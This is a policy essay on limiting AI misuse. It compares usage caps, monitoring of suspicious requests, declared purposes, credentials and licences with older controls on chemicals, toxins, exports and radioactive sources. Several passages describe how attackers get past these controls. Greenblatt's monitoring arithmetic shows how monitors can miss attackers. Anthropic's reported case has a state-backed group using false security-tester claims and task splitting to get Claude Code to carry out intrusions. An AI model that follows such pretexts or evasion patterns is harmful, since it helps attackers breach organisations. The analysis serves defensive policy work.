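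Benchmarking is unusual work, and AI companies publish little about how usage varies among ordinary software teams. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 programmers each run a coding agent that sends the model 100,000 tokens of code and history 50 times an hour. Together they send 100 million tokens an hour, as much as AISI allowed for an entire attack. Much of that would be repeated text billed at a discount, so the team would pay less than the token count suggests. Still, Anthropic offers 10 million input tokens a minute, presumably because some customers want that many, and at that rate 100 million takes ten minutes.

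A usage threshold can separate attackers from legitimate users only if causing harm takes more volume than nearly all legitimate use, and the reverse seems to be true here. A cap of $40 a month would block the quickest Zero Energy run, but also a great deal of professional programming. A cap of $20,000 would not affect most small teams, but it would stop very few attackers. Many caps in between might well block a larger share of legitimate business users than of attackers, which would make them worse than blocking accounts at random.

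Dangerous biology questions would be even harder to detect by usage volume. A hundred exchanges of 5,000 tokens each total 500,000 tokens, which cost at most $25 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. An office worker who summarises long reports could use that many tokens in a morning.

Total volume may be more useful for triggering a mild response, just as 150 kilograms of acetone triggers paperwork. A company could ask for identification once an account had spent $50, or look more closely when a new account's use jumped. Most of the people it checked would be innocent, so the check would have to be quick. Someone could avoid it by spreading the work over many accounts.

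### How many chances a monitor gets

Counting only suspicious requests looks more promising. Ryan Greenblatt assessed how well this might work in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current. He accepts that determined users will sometimes trick a model into answering, and asks whether a company could catch them before they learn enough to do serious harm.

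Greenblatt's main case is a small group of people who want to make a biological weapon but lack the expertise. He assumes that they would need many hours of advice, and therefore at least hundreds of requests. The company would remove sensitive biology from its general model and offer it through a separate service, at perhaps five times the price, to customers who had shown identification such as a passport. Several monitoring models would score the requests, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. A customer caught seeking help with a weapon would lose access permanently, and the company would refer the case to the FBI.

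For the calculation, he supposes that the experts can afford to read one request in 1,000, that misuse takes 100 requests, and that the monitors catch each of those with a probability of only 5%. The attacker escapes if the monitors miss all 100, so:

Chance of at least one catch = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Monitors that miss 19 dangerous requests out of 20 would therefore still catch nearly every attacker, because one catch is enough. The result depends heavily on how many requests the attacker needs. For an attacker who needs only ten, the chance of being caught is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table also covers monitors weaker than Greenblatt supposed.

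| Requests needed | Chance of a catch if each is caught 5% of the time | Chance of a catch if each is caught 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% |

If ten requests are enough, the monitors would have to catch each one with a probability of 40%, eight times the earlier 5%, to get back to a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. At 5%, the first catch comes on average at the twentieth request, which is early enough if the attacker needs 100 answers but often too late if they need ten. Human reviewers also take time to read flagged requests, so Greenblatt suggests pausing accounts with many of them until the review is done.

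Greenblatt considered whether between one and 30 requests could be dangerous, for instance if a model occasionally supplied a very good idea. He thought this probably would not help much, but acknowledged that the whole question might depend on it and that he was not a biosecurity expert. Models have improved enormously since then and can give more help in each answer. A single instruction can also set an agent working for hours, so the company would probably have to monitor the agent's steps as well as the user's messages.

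The formula also assumes that each request gives the monitors an independent chance of catching the attacker. Suppose that half of all attackers phrase their requests in a way the monitors never recognise, while the monitors catch 10% of the other half's requests. The average is still 5% per request, but the chance of catching an attacker over 100 requests falls from 99.4% to about 50%. Greenblatt recognises this danger and proposes using monitors that differ from one another, so that whatever fools one is less likely to fool the rest. He would also have teams of biologists and AI experts try about 50 dangerous requests to see whether the system caught them. If the 5% figure held for every request, the system would catch at least one of the 50 in 92% of such tests.

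Legitimate users mainly lose privacy. If the monitors send one harmless request in 1,000 to an expert, a biologist who makes 1,000 such requests has a 63% chance of having at least one read. The biologist still gets an answer, so this is a lighter burden than a refusal.

With a 99.4% catch rate, about one in 200 attackers would still get through, so the rate is not enough if many people try. Greenblatt therefore proposes a second threshold, on the number of suspected attackers. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to make biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the biology service or make the monitoring substantially more reliable.

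### Why cybercrime has a different threshold

Greenblatt sets a much looser limit for hacking than for biology, where a few hundred requests from one customer could be too many. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so he expected AI to add to the harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, unless it became far better than they are. So each extra request adds only a little damage. He suggests that limiting cybercrime requests to 100,000 might be enough to keep total damage below $100 million, or about $1,000 per request.

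The biology limit therefore applies to each customer, while the cybercrime limit applies to all customers' requests combined. The limits also differ because a company can put advanced biology in a separate service, but a model that is good at programming will also be able to hack, and checking every programmer's identity may not be feasible. Greenblatt would have the company estimate the total number of cybercrime requests and the damage they cause, and require identity checks only if the estimate passed a set level.

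The Zero Energy result makes the $1,000 figure look less safe. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 requests to break into one network. The 100,000 requests would cover 100 break-ins, which at $50 per break-in would cost an attacker $5,000. Total damage would exceed $100 million if the average victim lost more than $1 million, which is quite possible for large companies. A model that can carry out the whole attack lets one customer do serious harm, so cybercrime may now need a limit per customer as well.

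Longer attacks give monitors more chances to catch them. If monitors have a 0.5% chance of catching each request, they have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one in 1,000, again assuming that each request is an independent chance. But the company would have to act within hours, since the fastest Zero Energy run took less than six. The reviewer would also need to know who had permission to attack the network, because a security tester hired by its owner could send the same requests.

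### How thresholds on training compute aged

Governments have already set numerical thresholds for AI, but these apply to training models rather than using them. They are measured in total arithmetic operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ansari lists the EU threshold as in force and the American one as revoked, and notes that neither counts the computing a model uses after training.

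In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave evidence that the higher number had quickly become outdated. He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many models used "considerably less", and reports that the figures include the later stages of training. A reply to the post notes that the largest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶, since the claim covers only "most" models.

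The executive order's reporting threshold was above any publicly known training run when it was set. If the order had stayed in force, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have been below it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it probably still covers many of them. The AI Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold and designate models on other grounds, which makes the rules less likely to become outdated.

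If the training computation needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, one that took 9 × 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ two years later. A developer can also make up for less training by letting the model do more work on each question. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations when the model answers once might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts.

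In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure, pretraining loss (or perplexity), which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from the evaluation organisation METR who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than the amount of computing alone, because so much recent progress had come from efficiency.

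Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports his example of three versions of Claude Sonnet that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own.

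Anthropic would prefer to combine independent evaluators inside the companies with tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much of AI development it does. A usage threshold would need similar upkeep, because someone would have to remeasure how many tokens an attack takes with each new model.

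## Declared purpose, from end-use statements to AI access forms

An AI company that cannot tell an attacker from a defender by how much they use a model can ask them what they are using it for. Sellers of chemicals, machine tools and toxins have asked buyers the same question for decades. Because dishonest buyers will lie, the laws that require sellers to ask seldom rely on the answer alone. They also specify what the seller should compare the answer with, how long to keep it, and when to stop accepting it as true.

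### The customer's statement for explosives precursors

In the EU, members of the public are either banned from buying the stronger explosives precursors or need a licence, but businesses can buy them without one. Whether a buyer counts as a business depends on the purpose of the purchase. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) defines a professional user as someone with a "demonstrable need" for the chemical in their trade, business or profession. Farmers, including part-time farmers with farms of any size, qualify when they buy it for the farm but count as members of the public when they buy it for a hobby.

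Under Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, a supplier must ask the customer before a sale for its representative's proof of identity, its company details, its line of business and the product's intended use. The European Union's *Customer's Statement* (2019), a form annexed to the regulation, puts the intended use in the same row as the product, its amount and its concentration. The signatory declares that the product will be used only as stated, and will go to another customer only if that customer makes a similar declaration. Countries do not have to adopt the form, but the European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) recommend that sellers use it.

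The seller must then judge whether the stated use fits the customer's trade. A false but plausible statement can pass this check. The seller should also check that the person is authorised to buy for the company. The European Commission gives the example of a university student who knows the university's address and tax number and can talk convincingly about the chemical, but probably has no authority to order it.

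The check on identity is stricter than the check on purpose. The regulation requires sellers only to "request" proof of identity from business customers, which could mean filing whatever the customer sends without checking it. The Standing Committee on Precursors' *Additional guidance on ‘Verification upon sale’* (2024), written by officials and industry experts, argues that sellers must verify the proof, because the article is headed "Verification upon sale" and would otherwise add nothing. The committee extends the check to delivery, so that the goods do not reach someone without authority to receive them. Sellers can inspect a passport or a delivery site, but they can check the intended use only by comparing it with the customer's trade.

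A business that has passed the check does not have to repeat it for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones. The Commission's examples include a much larger quantity without a logical explanation, a new delivery address and a new method of payment. Sellers keep the information for 18 months because, according to the regulation's preamble, a bomb-maker may act long after the purchase.

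### The farm behind the 2011 Norway attack

The plausibility test works best against people who state an implausible purpose. An accountant who requests a farm chemical for office use will fail it, but someone with a farm will probably pass.

Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, had registered a farming company and rented a farm. He bought fertiliser through the company from an agricultural supplier and used it in the bomb he set off in Oslo. The supplier later said the order was ordinary for a farm. The present EU rules did not exist then, but their test of purpose probably would not have stopped the sale. The company was registered, the farm was real, and farms buy fertiliser, so a declaration of farm use would have been false only about his intention.

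Norwegian customs had given the security police a list of people who had bought from a chemical seller abroad, and the list included Breivik. Norway's official commission of inquiry concluded in 2012 that the security police could have become aware of him before the attack, though it found no grounds for saying that they could and should have prevented it. The declared business purpose gave the supplier a reason not to look further. A farm's fertiliser order and a small purchase from abroad are each unremarkable, but they would have been more informative together.

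### End-use statements and red flags in exports

Exporters of dual-use goods often have to obtain an end-use statement, in which the foreign buyer names the final user, describes what the goods are for, and usually promises not to pass them on without permission. The exporter may not be able to visit the buyer's factory, so the rules focus on what should make the exporter doubt the statement.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, which licenses American dual-use exports, allows exporters to rely on what customers tell them and to repeat it in licence documents "unless red flags oblige you to take verification steps". A published list from BIS (1996) gives examples of red flags:

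- The customer does not know how the product performs but still wants it.
- The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The final destination is a freight forwarding firm.
- The buyer is evasive about whether the product will stay in the country.

Most of these signs are mismatches between the statement and how a real user would behave. For example, a genuine buyer of a complicated factory machine normally wants somebody to install it. A liar can easily write a good statement, but continuing to behave like a genuine customer takes more knowledge and sometimes more money.

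BIS also tells exporters "Do not self-blind", meaning they must not cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business. Without that rule, exporters would be safest learning as little as possible. American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a company gains little by not asking an obvious question.

Governments can also control unlisted goods because of their purpose. Under the "catch-all" clause in the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if the government has told the exporter that the item is or may be intended for use in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The EU replaced that regulation in 2021 but kept a clause of this kind. An ordinary pump can therefore need a licence because of who is buying it. This partly solves the substitution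 problem found in lists of chemicals, since a buyer who switches to an unlisted model of pump is still covered. But the clause works only if somebody finds out the real purpose, so the pump is exported without a licence if the government has no intelligence and the buyer's story raises no suspicion.

### Small amounts of listed toxins

The United States keeps a list of "select agents and toxins" that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories that hold them must register, and transfers between laboratories need government approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins* exempts a toxin if the lead researcher, treating doctor, vet or commercial supplier holding it controls no more than a set amount at any one time. The limit ranges from one milligram to ten grams, depending on the toxin.

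Below the limit, a declared purpose partly replaces government approval. The supplier must use "due diligence" and record the recipient, the amount of toxin transferred, and the legitimate need for it, such as research or protection against disease. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Interpretation* (2019) confirmed that a laboratory may transfer an exempt amount without the usual authorisation form if it makes this check.

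According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance*, the government added the check because someone might stockpile through a series of exempt orders. The limit applies to what a person holds, not what they buy over time, so someone who has used up one shipment may order another. In one example in the guidance, a recipient asks for more after a week and says the first shipment is gone. The supplier may send it if it believes the recipient needs more and is not worried about stockpiling. The guidance does not require proof that the first shipment was used.

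Suppliers can document the need by having the recipient fill in a form, or by writing down what they already know about the recipient's work. The second method could well be better, because a company that has supplied a laboratory for ten years and read its publications knows things that a new customer could not easily invent.

The regulations are slightly inconsistent about how much the supplier must establish. The main rule refers to the need "claimed by the recipient", which, read literally, would require only a completed form. The parallel rule for registered laboratories in the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to document that the recipient "has a legitimate need". The guidance is closer to the stricter reading, because under it suppliers should take reasonable steps to ensure that the need is real, although it also states that due diligence has no absolute standard. Officials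 can inspect the paperwork without warning, so they can at least check how careful the supplier was, even if they cannot tell whether the customer was honest.

### What a declaration can do when it may be false

Having to declare a purpose can deter some people from buying. Someone acting on impulse may give up when a shop asks for a passport and a signature. How many do so is hard to know, because nobody counts the purchases that people never attempt. A determined attacker with time to prepare is the least likely to be deterred. The EU began restricting sales of explosives precursors in 2014, with some countries using licences or registration, but the preamble to its 2019 regulation says that the restrictions had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" them.

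A declared purpose can also create liability for lying. Prosecutors may need only the signed statement and a phone call to prove that it was false, whereas intent to build a weapon is difficult to prove before the weapon exists. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist, obtained plague bacteria from a commercial culture collection by misrepresenting himself and his laboratory. Merely possessing the bacteria was not then a federal crime, so prosecutors based their case on the false order, and Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress tightened the rules on transfers in 1996. Under the current EU regulation, a person who poses as a business to buy a restricted chemical for private use is still legally a member of the public and generally breaks the law by possessing it without a licence, and the signed statement becomes evidence.

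Liability deters only people whom the law can reach and who expect to be alive to stand trial, so it restrains a careless company more than a suicide bomber or a foreign intelligence service.

Asking about purpose also gives the seller grounds to refuse. A shop assistant who turns a customer away because of how they look has a poor reason and may be discriminating unlawfully, but a customer who cannot say what the chemical does gives the assistant something specific to act on and report. EU law allows a seller to refuse a sale if there are reasonable grounds to doubt the stated use. Harris's supplier grew suspicious when he phoned to ask why his order was late. It had already shipped the bacteria, but its report led the police to him.

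Lastly, the declaration gives the seller a baseline for judging the buyer's later conduct. If a bakery buys the same amount of a cleaning chemical every month and suddenly wants ten times as much sent to a new address, the order no longer matches what the bakery declared. This works even if the declaration was false, because a buyer who lied must either keep behaving as declared or do something that doesn't fit.

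Declarations are probably most useful to AI companies as a baseline for judging later use. A chemical supplier can't see what happens to its goods after delivery and has no further contact with the customer until the next order, whereas the provider of a hosted model sees every request. If a customer has said that it analyses malicious software for one bank, and its account begins probing the networks of several hospitals, the provider can notice the same day. For this to work, the provider has to store the declaration where its monitoring systems can read it. The declaration also has to be specific, because "cybersecurity research" would describe the work for the bank and the probing of the hospitals equally well.

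### A purpose typed into a prompt

Most statements of purpose that AI models receive come with none of this. A user writes "I am a security tester" in the chat, and the model decides how much weight to give that claim.

A model that gives too much weight to a user's declared purpose can end up helping an attacker. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on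 their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

The false purpose had got past the model, but Anthropic eventually noticed the group's suspicious activity, investigated it and banned the accounts. A declared purpose on file might have helped Anthropic catch the group sooner. Few security firms have permission to test 30 unrelated organisations at once, some of them government agencies. If Anthropic had known which clients an account was meant to serve, it could have asked about the others.

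Models can also err by holding an honest explanation against the user, as seems to have happened to the students in the defence competition. A false explanation helped the team of spies. Because users control what they write in the chat, Wybitul would look for context outside it.

Some simple arithmetic shows why an unverified sentence tells a provider so little. Let the odds be the number of attackers for each legitimate user among those who make a certain request. After hearing a statement of purpose, the provider can update them:

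New odds = old odds × (share of attackers who make the statement ÷ share of legitimate users who make it)

Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask for a particular kind of help is an attacker. If attackers claim to be security testers as often as honest users do, the claim does not change those odds. If attackers have learned that the claim works and make it more often than honest users, who may not bother, the claim makes it more likely that the person is an attacker.

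Suppose the provider instead asks for a signed declaration and an identity check, and 60% of legitimate users complete it but only 6% of attackers do. The fraction is 0.1, so about one in 10,000 people who get through is an attacker. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The declaration helps because fewer attackers are willing and able to make it, even though its content may be word for word the same as the sentence in the chat. In this example, 40% of legitimate users also go without access.

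A declaration made for an account has other advantages over one made in a prompt. A user whose story fails in a chat can try a different one a minute later without penalty, and the new conversation may hold no trace of the first. An applicant who changes their story between two signed forms leaves both on file. A company that lies on a form can also lose access that its staff depend on.

### OpenAI's contract for security work

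OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak, makes the declaration part of a contract. Approved customers get fewer refusals on security work. *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of OpenAI's application form, includes the terms in English as they stood in August 2026. They apply to organisations and form part of the customer's main agreement with OpenAI.

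**Accuracy.** The customer warrants that the information in the application is "true and correct in all respects". False or misleading information is a material breach, which in most contracts lets the other side end the agreement. The employee who submits the form promises only that the information is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge after proper checks. An honest mistake could therefore put the company in breach even though the employee did not lie. The employee also confirms that they have authority to sign, a requirement that the Commission's university student would not meet.

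**Duty to update.** The customer must tell OpenAI about material changes to what it submitted for as long as it uses the programme. The next sentence of the terms is stricter and treats failure to report any change as a material breach, which, read literally, could include a new telephone number. The duty resembles the EU's rule on orders that deviate from earlier ones, but here the customer is responsible for noticing the change. A dishonest company will not report that its purpose has changed, and even an honest one may forget to. The clause mainly spares OpenAI a later dispute over whether an old declaration still applied.

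**Approved use cases.** OpenAI's terms let the customer use the programme only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only through its own staff. They separately define cyber abuse, which includes unauthorised access, stealing credentials or data, destructive software and similar acts. The definition allows malware analysis, authorised testing and planning exercises in which staff play the attackers, provided that these do not enable real harm or target live systems without permission. Nearly every forbidden act has a permitted counterpart, and the difference is usually whether the system's owner has agreed. The terms do not require customers to submit the owner's agreement before each test, although OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time.

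**Credentials.** Without OpenAI's written consent, the customer may not share its approved accounts and keys with outsiders or sell them access to what the accounts can do. OpenAI's *Business terms* already forbid ordinary customers from sharing their credentials. Under the security programme, only staff with a valid need may have access, and the customer is responsible for everything done with its credentials and must immediately report any suspected use outside the approved purposes. These rules are stricter than the EU customer's statement, which lets a buyer pass a chemical on to someone who makes a similar declaration. OpenAI says individual members also need a physical security key to keep their access, which makes an account harder to steal and somewhat less convenient to lend.

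**Suspension.** OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, or demand further assurances, whenever it considers this necessary. It does not have to prove that the customer lied. OpenAI has given itself much more freedom than a chemical seller has in the EU, where the seller needs reasonable grounds for doubt to refuse a business customer under the regulation. This freedom is useful against attackers, but it also means that a security company could lose a service its work depends on without proof that it lied.

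**Indemnity.** If someone uses the approved credentials in breach of these terms and a third party claims compensation, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, including legal fees. The usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The clause has little effect on a shell company with no assets, but for an established company it is perhaps the one most likely to change behaviour, because an uninsured loss of unknown size gives the company's lawyers a reason to ask who can use the credentials.

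The contract is therefore strongest against misuse by someone inside a real organisation, or carelessness that lets an outsider in. The group that Anthropic described would not have feared a claim for damages, but it would have had to produce an organisation and people who could pass OpenAI's checks, which takes longer than typing a statement of purpose.

Under more recent OpenAI guidance, approved customers get fewer refusals only after an administrator enables the programme for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must then switch it on, as it is off by default. Customers must also keep the programme out of products that serve their own clients. Security work therefore reaches OpenAI separately from the customer's other traffic. This may make the declared purpose more useful, because a monitor should find it easier to see when the work stops resembling what the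 customer described. OpenAI lists intended use, identity and risk among the factors it considers when deciding whether to approve an applicant.

### Evidence that is harder to make up

Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would decide which credential unlocks which category of knowledge. In the pathogen biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, laboratory protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify the model's answer as the model writes it and check whether the user has the credential for that category. If the classifier was confident, a user without the credential would get a refusal naming the missing verification. If it was unsure, the system could answer and keep a more detailed log.

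The proposal partly targets attackers who split a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones, as the spies did with their tasks. A filter that checks each question separately may allow them all. If the questions fall in a restricted category, the attacker needs a credential for each one, however it is worded.

Wybitul argues that a provider could start without making anyone worse off, by asking for verification only where the model would otherwise refuse. Users who declined to verify would get the refusal they would have had anyway. Safety would be reduced, however, unless verification kept out nearly all the people the refusal used to stop. Requiring credentials for answers that are now freely available is a harder choice, because legitimate users would lose access they already have. Wybitul also accepts that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs,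 that certificates are not available in every country, and that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. The framework is conceptual, and Wybitul did not test it on users.

Credentials also give different information from declarations. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder has been trained to handle pathogens, but not why the holder wants a particular answer from an AI model. The US Justice Department concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could be tried. If that is right, the sender had better credentials than almost anyone who would apply to an AI company for access.

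*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) separately considers restricting dangerous capabilities by use case and by user. A use-case policy sets out what people may do with a capability, such as looking for flaws in their own company's code, while a user policy sets out who may have it, such as staff of vetted security firms. A provider with only a use-case policy has to guess whether a request that fits the policy is honest, and one with only a user policy would let a vetted firm do anything with the capability. With both, a provider can compare what customers do for a living with what they want, as EU chemical sellers have to do.

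OpenAI's terms both approve named organisations and limit them to named purposes. Wybitul's categories are closer to a user policy, because users need a credential that depends on the subject matter.

### What a provider still cannot verify

A provider can check some parts of a declaration. It can confirm that a company exists, that a person works there, and that the person is authorised to sign for it. It could often also confirm permission to test a system, by asking the system's owner or having the customer show that it controls the system. Confirming each permission would be slow for a firm with hundreds of clients, many of whom want their security tests kept confidential.

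Permission does not settle every case, because much security research examines a copy of widely used software on the researcher's own computer, which normally needs nobody else's agreement. A flaw in that copy is usually present in everyone else's. Two researchers with the same credentials could make the same declaration and find the same flaw, and one could report it to the manufacturer while the other sold it to criminals. Their accounts would look the same to the provider up to that point, and the provider would not see the sale.

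## Licences and access tiers

Even if an AI company cannot find out whether a researcher will sell a software flaw, it can choose carefully who gets access and cut them off later. Governments do both with licences. A seller who relies on a buyer's declared purpose has to judge the claim at the time of sale, but if the buyer needs a licence, an official examines them beforehand and can ask for documents, search criminal records or visit the premises. The licence specifies which goods the holder may have and often how much. It usually expires after some years, so the holder has to pass the checks again, and the issuer can revoke it if the holder breaks the rules.

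When buyers need a licence, sellers have less to judge, but someone still has to confirm that the licence is genuine and covers the order. American auditors have shown why this check matters by buying radioactive material with forged licences.

### Banning or licensing explosives precursors

France bans private individuals from buying the stronger explosives precursors, while Sweden lets them apply for a licence to buy some of them. Under the EU regulation, officials deciding on a licence must consider the applicant's need for the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant plans to store it, and any criminal convictions the applicant has anywhere in the EU. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt the stated use. A licence can cover one purchase or several and lasts at most three years, but officials can suspend or revoke it sooner.

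A ban is easier to run than a licensing scheme because nobody has to assess applicants, shop staff don't have to recognise a licence, and police who find a restricted chemical in a private home don't have to ask whether its owner had permission. Licensing gives honest hobbyists a lawful way to get the chemical and lets the authorities know who has it. It may also reduce lying, because someone facing a ban can pose as a business, which needs no licence under the regulation. Because of this exemption, neither policy would have affected a buyer like Breivik, who had a registered farming company.

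American rules on radioactive sources require businesses to have licences too, and auditors have tested those rules three times with fake companies.

### Five categories of radioactive source

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to find flaws in welds. Each source is a small amount of radioactive material, usually sealed in a capsule. Governments worry that terrorists could use a "dirty bomb" to scatter the material with ordinary explosives. Owners in the United States generally need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 40 "agreement states" that issue licences in its place.

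In 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency ranked quantities of radioactive material in five categories. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) defines the categories relative to the smallest amount that could permanently injure someone. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* describes what could happen to a person who held an unshielded source or kept it nearby.

| Category | Amount, as a multiple of the smallest that could cause permanent injury | Effect of close contact | Does the US track each source and make sellers confirm licences with a regulator? |
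|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Permanent injury likely after a few minutes | Yes |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Permanent injury possible after minutes to hours | Yes |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Permanent injury possible after several hours | No |
| 4 and 5 | Less than 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | No |

The international agency considers category 3 dangerous, but the American rules become much looser below category 2. For categories 1 and 2, staff with unescorted access need a background check and fingerprinting. Before each sale, the seller must confirm with the regulator, directly or through an online system, that the buyer's licence is genuine and covers the order. The online system also checks whether the buyer already has more than the licence allows. For category 3, sellers must check that the buyer has a licence but do not have to ask the regulator.

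### GAO's fake companies in 2007 and 2016

For the 2007 test, GAO's investigators invented two businesses with post office boxes as addresses, and applied to the NRC for one licence and to an agreement state for another. The NRC granted its licence within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. A senator briefed on the test told the newspaper that nobody at the NRC had checked whether the company was legitimate, and that an official had helped to fill in the form. The investigators used an altered copy of the licence to get two suppliers to agree to ship devices that together contained a category 3 quantity. The investigators withdrew the state application when the examiners said they would visit the office.

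An NRC commissioner said at the time, "We've fixed the problem," and the NRC did make substantial changes. It told licensing officials to stop presuming good faith and to visit applicants they did not know. It began tracking individual sources in 2009 and opened the online verification system in 2013, but the tracking and the compulsory verification covered only categories 1 and 2. In 2009, NRC staff had recommended tracking category 3 as well, but the proposal failed when the commissioners split two to two.

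For its next test, published in 2016, GAO set up three fake companies that were meant to fail the new site visits. It rented premises for them, two in agreement states and one in a state that the NRC regulates directly, but left the premises empty and did nothing to make them look like working businesses. Each company applied for a licence to buy a source just below category 2.

Two of the three regulators caught the deception. One asked detailed questions about the business, requested a state business licence that the company did not have, and reported that it could not verify the work history of the supposed radiation safety officer. The other pointed out that the building drawings were wrong and wanted to "see everything that is in place right before you go into business". The third state's official accepted promises to build the facilities, hire staff and install secure storage later,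 and handed over the licence at the end of the visit.

Past ratings would not have identified the state that issued the licence as the weak regulator. It had satisfactory marks in every area of its latest NRC review and used the longest application form of the three. One of the regulators that refused had recently been under closer NRC supervision because of staffing problems. The state that issued the licence later concluded that its reviewer had not followed all the procedures, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Three applications are too few to show how often officials make this mistake.

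GAO then used the genuine licence to get a signed commitment from one supplier, and an altered copy to get a second supplier's agreement. Each source was in category 3, but the two added up to a category 2 quantity. A buyer who asked for that quantity openly would have faced much stricter security requirements. Neither supplier had to check the licence with the regulator, and no official system combined the two orders.

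### Forged licences in 2022

In the test reported in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO set up shell companies, five of them according to the NRC, and gave sellers forged licences instead of applying to a regulator. Two American sellers accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped category 3 material. The earlier tests had ended with commitments to sell, but this one led to actual deliveries. An investigator inspected each package at the point of delivery and refused it, so the material stayed under the control of the shipper or seller.

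A purchase from a foreign seller failed because the seller contacted the state that had supposedly issued the licence. The state recognised the forgery and called the FBI, which contacted GAO. American rules did not require the seller to check, and GAO notes that doing so went against the seller's financial interest. Checking a licence with the regulator can evidently catch a forgery that sellers would otherwise accept.

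GAO did not try to buy category 1 or 2 quantities, because sellers of those quantities have to verify licences. The NRC takes this to mean that GAO considers the controls on larger quantities effective. GAO does regard verification as an obstacle to forgers, but its covert tests provide no direct evidence of how well verification works for those purchases.

### The NRC's reply and the dispute over category 3

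In its reply, the NRC said that replacing the roughly 20,000 paper licences would be impractical and too expensive. It pointed out that regulators already verified the roughly 11,000 transfers of category 1 and 2 material each year. It agreed that sellers should verify category 3 licences too, and began drafting a rule. But it declined to issue an immediate order, because it did not think a dirty bomb with category 3 material would do enough harm to justify that step.

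The NRC and GAO disagree mainly about what counts as harm. When it sets security rules, the NRC considers deaths and severe injuries from radiation. GAO would include evacuations, cleanup and lost business. In 2019, an accidental leak at a University of Washington building released only a category 4 quantity and cost $156 million. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) also cites Sandia National Laboratories estimates that an attack with category 1 or category 3 quantities could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage. A threshold has to be below the smallest harmful amount, which is far larger under the NRC's definition of harm than under GAO's.

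NRC staff estimated that the most expensive option for tracking category 3 sources and licences would cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, or $45 million over 20 years, in 2023 dollars. Assuming an attack would cost $24 billion, tracking would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one over those 20 years by about 0.2 percentage points. The staff judged the risk too low to justify the cost. Tracking would also do little against someone who stole a source and used it before anyone noticed.

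In March 2024, the NRC's commissioners split two to two on the draft verification rule, which ended it. GAO still listed its call for compulsory verification as open in March 2026. The NRC had also postponed work on security features for licence documents to focus on modernising the online verification system, and it expected to finish that work in early 2027. According to GAO, a bill to require both tracking and verification had made no progress by February 2026, a year after its introduction. The clearest improvement since the 2016 test is guidance from 2019 that requires an in-person visit to every unknown applicant. GAO accepts that this fulfils one of its recommendations.

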